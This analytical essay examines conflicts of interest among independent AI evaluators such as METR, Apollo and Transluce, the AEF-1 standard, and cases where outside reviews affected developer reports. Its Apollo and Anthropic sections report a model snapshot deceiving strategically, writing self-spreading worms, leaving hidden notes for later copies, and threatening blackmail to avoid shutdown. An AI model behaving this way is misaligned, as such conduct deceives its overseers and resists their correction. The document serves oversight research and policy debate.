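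Before AEF-1, *Audit Cards* (2025) drew on 28 earlier works to suggest what an evaluation report should disclose, including who the auditors are, what resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed their work. An audit card only describes these circumstances, while AEF-1 also sets a minimum that an evaluation must meet to count as independent.

### Bak-Coleman's critique

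In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) first examined the people and money behind the Forum's twelve members. His main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the twelve. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. He also helped found the Forecasting Research Institute. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser at Transluce.

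These careers don't show that anyone changed a finding. Someone who has worked at OpenAI may be better at noticing what the company has left out. But the Forum asks companies to admit several evaluators so that their views will differ, and their views are likely to differ less if the same people helped set up several of those evaluators.

After the first article, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and published his second article on 3 December. He complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages, while medical journal editors use a one-page policy. He also complains that its 39 references almost all concern AI and ignore the long research literature on conflicts of interest. His five objections to the standard's rules are more important, since a long document can still be good.

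The checklist asks only about people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so someone who resigned last month, has just finished a consulting project or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman gives three cases.

The most recent case is METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have disclosed the talks voluntarily, since the checklist doesn't require it.

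Even with the disclosure, it is unclear whether that person should have stayed on the team. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so a job that came with shares might have been worth a lot. It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred, since fast progress attracts investors but also alarms regulators.

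KSL reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This criticism is some evidence that the job talks didn't make METR timid, though readers can't tell what the person in the talks contributed to the review.

In the second case, Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor in the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated the same model. Both facts are public, on Hewitt's website and in OpenAI's system card, but the checklist doesn't require evaluators to connect them for readers. The two projects covered different subjects, so the conflict seems fairly mild.

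The third is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI and joined METR. Bak-Coleman cites a September 2025 post for the move. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI and others the following spring, credits Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure", but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his previous job.

AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly forbid control by that developer's competitors, so Anthropic could control a firm that evaluates OpenAI. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, which announced in April 2025 that Anthropic had invested in it. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

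Bak-Coleman acknowledges that these announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The greater danger may be to OpenAI, because Goodfire studies OpenAI's models during training and a competitor would value that information. The Forum's letter is stricter than its standard on this point. It says that frontier AI companies in general, not just the company under evaluation, should not own or govern embedded evaluators, but it doesn't say whether a small stake counts as ownership.

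In an invented example, a man leaves the AI company he started with his sister and gives her his shares. He then founds an evaluator with money from a charity run by their father, who invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this. The general duty to disclose conflicts might reveal it, if the man interpreted that duty as covering these ties.

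Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, the founder of the group where METR began. Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

That is a reasonable answer for the August report, provided that Christiano and OpenAI weren't already discussing the post. It doesn't cover the work METR agreed to do at OpenAI in November, when he was on the board. METR could address this by keeping the investigator off that project and telling readers it had done so.

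Bak-Coleman's other two objections are that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Of the five objections, the one about future access is the hardest to fix with a better checklist.

Neither the Forum nor METR appears to have published a reply to the December article. Either could argue that AEF-1 sets a minimum and that evaluators can disclose more, as METR seems to have done with the job talks. This argument is a weaker defence of the standard than of METR, because the standard exists partly for evaluators who would rather disclose less.

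### How other professions handle it

METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Under its full policy, staff should record the details of any conflict and what the person with the conflict contributed. They then consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published this information.

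Asking what outsiders would think of an arrangement is a good test, but METR applies it to itself and guesses the answer. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining that the AI companies were BP and Shell, and that charities funded by their investors paid for the groups that assessed them. Most people would be suspicious of that arrangement even if every researcher in it was honest. METR could ask a few outsiders to apply the test instead.

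Apollo Research has a firmer rule on financial ties. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. Its published norms don't mention a look-back period (how far back a past tie still counts), a cooling-off period (a wait before someone moves between a company and its evaluator) or staff rotation. Apollo describes these norms as only some details of its internal policy, which may contain more.

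Scientific journals commonly set a look-back period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. NIDDK, the American institute that funds research on diabetes and kidney disease, covers payments from the previous year in its guidance *Financial Disclosure for Multicenter Clinical Trials*. The guidance also covers "arrangements for future employment" and the interests of spouses, domestic partners and dependent children. Either look-back period would have covered Cunningham's move, and the provision on future employment would have covered the job talks at Anthropic.

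Two American heart associations have a rule that would suit cases like Goodfire's. When they write medical guidelines, they count a tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one the guideline discusses. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an AI evaluator with money from a rival of the company it evaluates could do the technical work and leave the conclusions to someone else.

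American financial auditors face stricter rules, which often remove a person from the work instead of just informing the reader:

- members of an audit team can't own shares in the client;
- people who used to work for the client can't audit the accounts for the period when they worked there;
- an auditor who is discussing a job with the client must report it and leave the team until the talks are over;
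- the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years;
- if someone on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or takes a top finance job there, the firm may have to wait a year before auditing the company again.

By these standards, Cunningham could probably have worked on the Frontier Risk Report, since it covered a period after he left OpenAI. The evaluator in talks with Anthropic would have had to step aside. A large accounting firm can replace someone fairly easily, but METR's team on the Anthropic assessment was so small that losing one person halfway through would have been a serious setback.

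Cooling-off periods would be even harder for AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want them both for company employees who become auditors and for auditors who join a company. California's legislators removed a 12-month wait for auditors joining a company from their law on AI auditors. According to Curi, an employee recently left Anthropic for METR. A blanket rule would have kept that person out of work that METR struggles to staff. METR could instead let recruits start immediately but keep them off assessments of their old employer for a year. METR would lose less expertise under this rule, and readers could easily check whether it was followed.

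Seven of the entries on METR's updates page between October 2025 and November 2026 concern only its work on Anthropic. Replacing METR every year would be wasteful, because its reviews are sharper when it knows the company well. Having different people lead successive reviews would help with the familiarity that comes from repeated work, much as an accounting firm keeps a client but changes the partner in charge.

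Financial auditors may also be liable if they give false assurance. *Independent evaluations*, from the US Department of Commerce's NTIA, reports one commenter's view that auditors facing this risk would need questions as close as possible to yes or no. Such questions would suit a check of whether a company followed its safety plan, but would be much harder to apply to a judgement that the risk from a model is "very low but not negligible".

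### The charge of effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and charities linked to the movement have funded much of the research on that threat. Critics of METR argue that it is too close to Anthropic because the two share a background in this movement.

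The charge comes partly from the American right. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeats several claims from the New York Post. It says Christiano used to share a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and worked with him at OpenAI. It also says METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism as a student, and that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford, which the article treats as a centre of the movement.

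Studying at Oxford is very weak evidence of a connection. A better example is Holden Karnofsky, whom the article mentions only in connection with Anthropic. He co-founded two of effective altruism's best-known organisations, GiveWell and what is now Coefficient Giving, and is married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela. He also led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, so when METR comments on that policy, it is assessing the work of someone who helped to shape METR's own idea for such policies.

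David Sacks, who has questioned METR's independence, separately accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI adviser. He meant that Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said.

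Sincere people can still be biased. Bak-Coleman's criticism isn't partisan, but he too has a view of his own, since he dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank claim. The charges against METR also imply different biases. If friendship with Anthropic affects its reports, they will be too favourable to the company, whereas a shared fear of AI would make them too alarming.

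There is some evidence of bias towards alarm in the wider field. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming because they relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions and supported exaggerated interpretations. The institute compared them to studies of the 1970s in which researchers, excited by the thought of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' signs. Sacks took this as proof that the method was designed to grab headlines, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

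One such headline came from an Anthropic experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Most coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to get this result and had blocked the model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended it as a way to teach people what the risks look like. The experiment showed what the model could do under pressure but did not measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

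The institute that made this criticism works with METR and has given it money, so belonging to the field doesn't stop people from criticising its methods. The institute's complaint about missing controls also suggests a practical remedy, since a control condition can expose a weak result whatever the researcher believes.

METR's defenders reply that few other people can do this work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said that the number of people able to evaluate these systems independently isn't growing fast enough, according to Business Standard. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in has also become less diverse, because Ryan Greenblatt, who represented Redwood Research,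 now appears on METR's staff list.

The alternatives also have problems. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems, but for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review one another's models, which would mean direct competitors evaluating each other. A former Trump adviser proposed the well-known programmer John Carmack, but one person would probably be unable to do all the work.

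The shortage is a good reason to let former AI company staff work as evaluators, but not a reason to leave their past employers off a checklist. Effective altruists have drafted tougher rules for themselves before. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long Term Future Fund, one of the movement's grant-makers, would exclude fund members from decisions about close family, romantic partners, and former partners if the relationship had ended less than a year earlier.

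### Why disclosure can't remove the pressure of future access

Disclosure helps most when a conflict belongs to one person, because readers can give that person's work less weight or the evaluating organisation can replace them. An organisation's wish to be invited back by the company it evaluates affects everyone who works there, so replacing one person doesn't remove the conflict. The company doesn't have to make threats, because every evaluator knows the company can choose another one next time.

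METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies influenced the Frontier Risk Report. The admission was unusually candid, but readers still can't tell which criticism METR left out. Almost every evaluator that relies on a company's permission could truthfully say the same. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel named its donors without explaining how it managed their influence. They stress that this omission isn't evidence of capture. An evaluator's hope for more access isn't evidence of capture either.

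Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports, but it still decides whether to renew the arrangement. The Forum's demand for protection from retaliation has a similar weakness. Retaliation is harder to recognise when a company declines to invite an evaluator back than when it sues, because the company can say that its priorities have changed.

A safe harbour for researchers who test public models without permission would reduce the pressure a little, because an evaluator that lost its access could still test the company's public models. The evaluator would no longer be able to examine the models the company uses internally.

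A legal right of access would go further. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The Act mentions access through the developer's ordinary interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules specifying that this includes model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It said the draft rules would reduce the risk of long legal battles over what the Commission may see.

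The right to have a model examined belongs to the Commission, so METR couldn't use it on its own initiative. But if the Commission appointed METR to examine a model, the developer couldn't deny it access in retaliation for an earlier report. METR would then need to stay on good terms with the Commission, which has its own political interests but doesn't sell the model.

Access rights are less useful if the company still picks the evaluator, as under Illinois' audit bill, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has the same reason to be lenient as one who wants to be invited back.

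A regulator that assigned AI evaluators to companies, as researchers assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat, could remove the evaluators' reason to please the companies. It could also enforce the rules on personal ties by checking each team's past employers, shareholdings and family connections, and sending someone else if it found a conflict. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An evaluator's future work would then depend more on whether its earlier findings held up than on whether the company liked them.

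Companies might be less forthcoming with an evaluator they hadn't chosen. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, and no law can make employees mention worrying results in informal conversation. A company that resented its assigned evaluator could hand over only the documents it was required to.

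## Whether outside evaluation changes decisions or only lends legitimacy

Outside evaluation has an effect only if someone acts differently because of it, and a developer can give an independent evaluator access, let it publish its findings and change nothing. If the evaluation does have an effect, the developer might delay a release, add a safeguard or correct a claim, or a public authority might apply a law. A delay or a new safeguard matters more than a corrected claim because it can protect people directly.

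Developers also test their own models and often find the same faults, so a change that follows an outside report may have been coming anyway. To judge whether the report influenced the change, readers can look at what the company already knew, whether the change matches the evaluator's request, and what reason the company gave.

Few cases are documented well enough to judge. In the three below, no outside evaluator is known to have delayed a release. It is also hard to find examples of a law being applied on the basis of an evaluator's evidence. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI covers the Hugging Face break-in, which METR helped to investigate, but the state could have sued using only OpenAI's own disclosures.

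### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests, it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo didn't think it was capable of causing a catastrophe, but advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally".

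Anthropic published this advice in its system card and said the findings largely matched its own tests. It blamed most of the behaviour on the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users start typing. Anthropic then discovered it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. The omission was only part of the explanation, and Anthropic had to change the training in several ways. The released model very rarely followed harmful system prompts.

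Anthropic would probably have fixed the problem without Apollo, since it had seen the problem itself and found the missing dataset. Anthropic called the increase Apollo found over the previous model "highly concerning", so Apollo's results may have made the work more urgent. Anthropic also had reasons to doubt that the model would behave as badly in ordinary use. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some scenarios used unconvincing names such as "SocialMedia Co."

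Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. That may be right, but Apollo could have measured again the particular problem it had found in the early version. Because the outside warning covered only that version, the public had to rely on Anthropic's word that the final one was better.

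### METR's recommendations on gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can retrain such a model for harmful purposes, and OpenAI can't withdraw it. Before the release, OpenAI therefore simulated an attacker by training the model to comply with dangerous requests and to get better at biology and hacking. It then checked whether the retrained model reached the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework.

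METR (2025) reviewed the method under narrow terms. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the testing and could be carried out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a flaw in that test could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as dangerous.

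| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models |
| Train the attacker's model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added biology procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and hacking scores rise when the model gets more computing power | Published this for one evaluation |
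| State what computing power, expertise and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | Defined these assumptions in its paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" capability | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. Its table shows that OpenAI adopted eight of the 17 recommendations, although METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The eight included only two of METR's six proposals for additional tests.

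OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers all the outside reviewers, who also included SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11, and it explained why it had declined three that reviewers considered urgent:

- OpenAI didn't give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best answer, because it expected little further gain.
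- It didn't drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, because this would have left a major gap.
- It didn't calculate how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse, because closed models had rarely refused the harmless substitute questions it used.

These three don't match any of METR's urgent items, so they presumably came from the other reviewers.

Of the three cases, this one provides the best evidence that outsiders changed something. OpenAI had already drafted its paper, the changes were specific, and OpenAI said it had made them in response to the reviewers. Its own staff might have noticed the faulty version of ProtocolQA eventually, but probably wouldn't have made all the changes before the release.

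The reviewers improved the evidence for OpenAI's decision but did not change the decision. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High" and published the weights. The review could still have mattered, since a higher score from better testing might have changed the decision.

The argument over the criteria continued after publication. When METR raised the criteria again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but didn't share them. But OpenAI's model card lists the recommendation on criteria as implemented, so a company's own count of the advice it has taken needs checking.

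METR's post originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft on this point. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR says the removal didn't affect its conclusions, but readers lost some detail about the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI hadn't fully adopted.

### Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic revised its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 after receiving METR's draft review, and METR lists the objections it then withdrew. METR had objected that Anthropic's argument treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training could also produce them. It had asked Anthropic to say more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form. It had also pointed out claims that Anthropic made without explaining its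 reasoning.

METR probably caused most of these corrections. The revised report arrived six days after METR's draft and addressed specific objections in it. But an internal Anthropic team was reviewing the same report and might have raised some of those objections anyway. METR expected the public version to have much the same content as the revised one.

The revision did not settle METR's two main disagreements, about the model recognising tests and the weak evidence on the limits of its abilities. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%, which would have been a new safeguard, whereas the other changes only improved a document. That recommendation was still in METR's second review.

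The November review, in which METR said that Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold, is a harder test of METR's influence. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.

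In a reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised new steps to strengthen safety and security. New safeguards would matter more than a corrected report. But it would be hard to credit METR with them, because McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic had started the project expecting progress to keep accelerating.

### The argument that evaluation does harm

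Some of the people most worried about AI think the world would be better off without these evaluators. One of them, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues that evaluations should get no further investment and recommends ControlAI as a better use of the money. The adviser's tie to ControlAI is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to dismiss it.

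The critic argues that a test result prevents harm only if something forces the developer to act on it. In explaining how its work could help, Apollo itself assumes that regulations will require both outside audits and action after worrying results. Without such rules, the critic says, evaluators can only give advice. The critic knew of no case where an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

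Some people who replied on the forum where the essay appeared pointed out that rules do exist, including the EU's Code of Practice and laws in California and New York. They are right that governments have started to regulate outside evaluation, but a duty to test a model, or to report who tested it, doesn't oblige a developer to stop when the result is bad.

The critic's strongest argument is that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Since experts disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone, the critic thinks developers should have to prove their research is safe before continuing. Under evaluations, the company continues until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators also can't certify that a model is safe, as the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges about its own tests.

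METR's reviews of risk reports partly avoid this problem, because Anthropic has to make the argument and METR looks for weaknesses in it. But in its spring review of the section on automated research, METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because it had other evidence, including its own tests. METR's judgement was probably correct, but a regulator might have sent the report back for better evidence, whereas METR in effect supplied part of the company's proof.

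One defence of evaluators is that the public already bears the burden of proof, because AI stays largely unregulated until someone persuades legislators to act. This accurately describes American politics, but it doesn't address the critic's point about who should bear the burden.

The critic also says that evaluation absorbs people and money that could support a campaign for limits. It lets staff and donors work on the risk of extinction without mentioning it in public, and officials may take their silence as a sign that the danger isn't urgent. The claim that evaluation draws resources away from a campaign is more plausible for money than for people. A donor can easily switch from METR to a campaign group, but a specialist in testing models might otherwise go to an AI company, since those companies compete with METR for staff.

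Another commenter worried that telling people what a model can't yet do makes them complacent, and suggested sharing mainly information that would prompt them to act. The commenter admitted that this reasoning was a weak basis for decisions. An evaluator that followed this suggestion would soon be useless, because nobody could trust its warnings if it hid reassuring results.

### What a passed test establishes

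A company may also benefit from an outside test simply because it took place. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a summary of METR's evaluation. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. A customer who skims the card will learn that an independent group tested the model and may take the test as approval.

METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and called its evaluation preliminary. It tried to find out whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would do so once staff used the new model. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and did not assess the model's alignment.

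METR attaches similar warnings to other reports. It said its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not cover alignment, misuse, the ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, persuasion or the effects of widespread use. It said it had also left out sabotage inside AI companies, partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer. Sato, who works at METR, defended OpenAI's right to review METR's GPT-5 report before publication on the grounds that the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". Beth Barnes has said in an interview that she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as meaningful oversight.

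METR can't fairly be accused of overselling its work, but it has no control over how others describe its tests. The people most likely to feel reassured are probably the least likely to read its warnings.

### Harms that the tests leave out

Groups such as AI Now object that a focus on catastrophic risk leaves out people whom AI is already harming. Measuring an AI system's time horizon or reviewing its sabotage risk would not reveal that it rejects qualified job applicants or helps an employer monitor workers unfairly. The affected people also have little say in the tests, because specialists usually choose which dangers to test for, write the tasks and decide what counts as failure.

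AI Now's concern is nearly the opposite of the ControlAI adviser's complaint that evaluators say too little about extinction, so evaluators can't satisfy both critics by changing their emphasis. The concern also applies to the law. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess four risks, all of them large-scale dangers. Discrimination isn't among them, though other parts of the AI Act cover uses such as hiring.

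In its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR said it lacked relevant expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. This suggests that it would also be a poor choice to assess hiring software.

METR's unusual access is another reason for it to specialise. Other researchers can already test public products for bias, so it makes sense for METR to study what they can't see. Other evaluators cover some present harms; Transluce, for example, has tested how models handle mental health.

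These are good reasons for METR to do one job well. They don't justify how donors and governments divide money between different kinds of evaluation, and they don't give affected people a say. Evaluators themselves could do more to include those people, for instance by asking patients to help decide what counts as a harmful answer in a mental health test.

### Whether regulation needs public evidence first

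Evaluators' defenders argue that public evidence has to come before effective regulation. A law requiring evaluations is easier to pass when methods and organisations for doing them already exist, because legislators then only have to make a voluntary practice compulsory. California's experience supports this, since business groups there argued against a bill to regulate AI auditors by citing the shortage of such auditors.

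One commenter compared AI to medicines. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that their products are effective as well as safe. Congress made this change after a public outcry over a disaster, and it could build on earlier regulation. This history is a reason to prepare methods and institutions in advance, but it also suggests that evidence alone may not persuade legislators to act before people get hurt.

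METR's November assessment is a good example of what public evidence can add. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. The result surprised many people, including METR's own team, and led some of them to expect powerful AI sooner.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, legislators still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusions can alert legislators to a problem, but they can't learn from the published version what is causing the acceleration.

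Governments can pass laws with very little public evidence. The EU agreed its AI Act before most of METR's assessments existed, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits. Public evidence matters more when a law is applied. An authority that wants to block a model or fine its developer has to prove something about the model or the company's conduct, which it can't do unless someone has collected the evidence.
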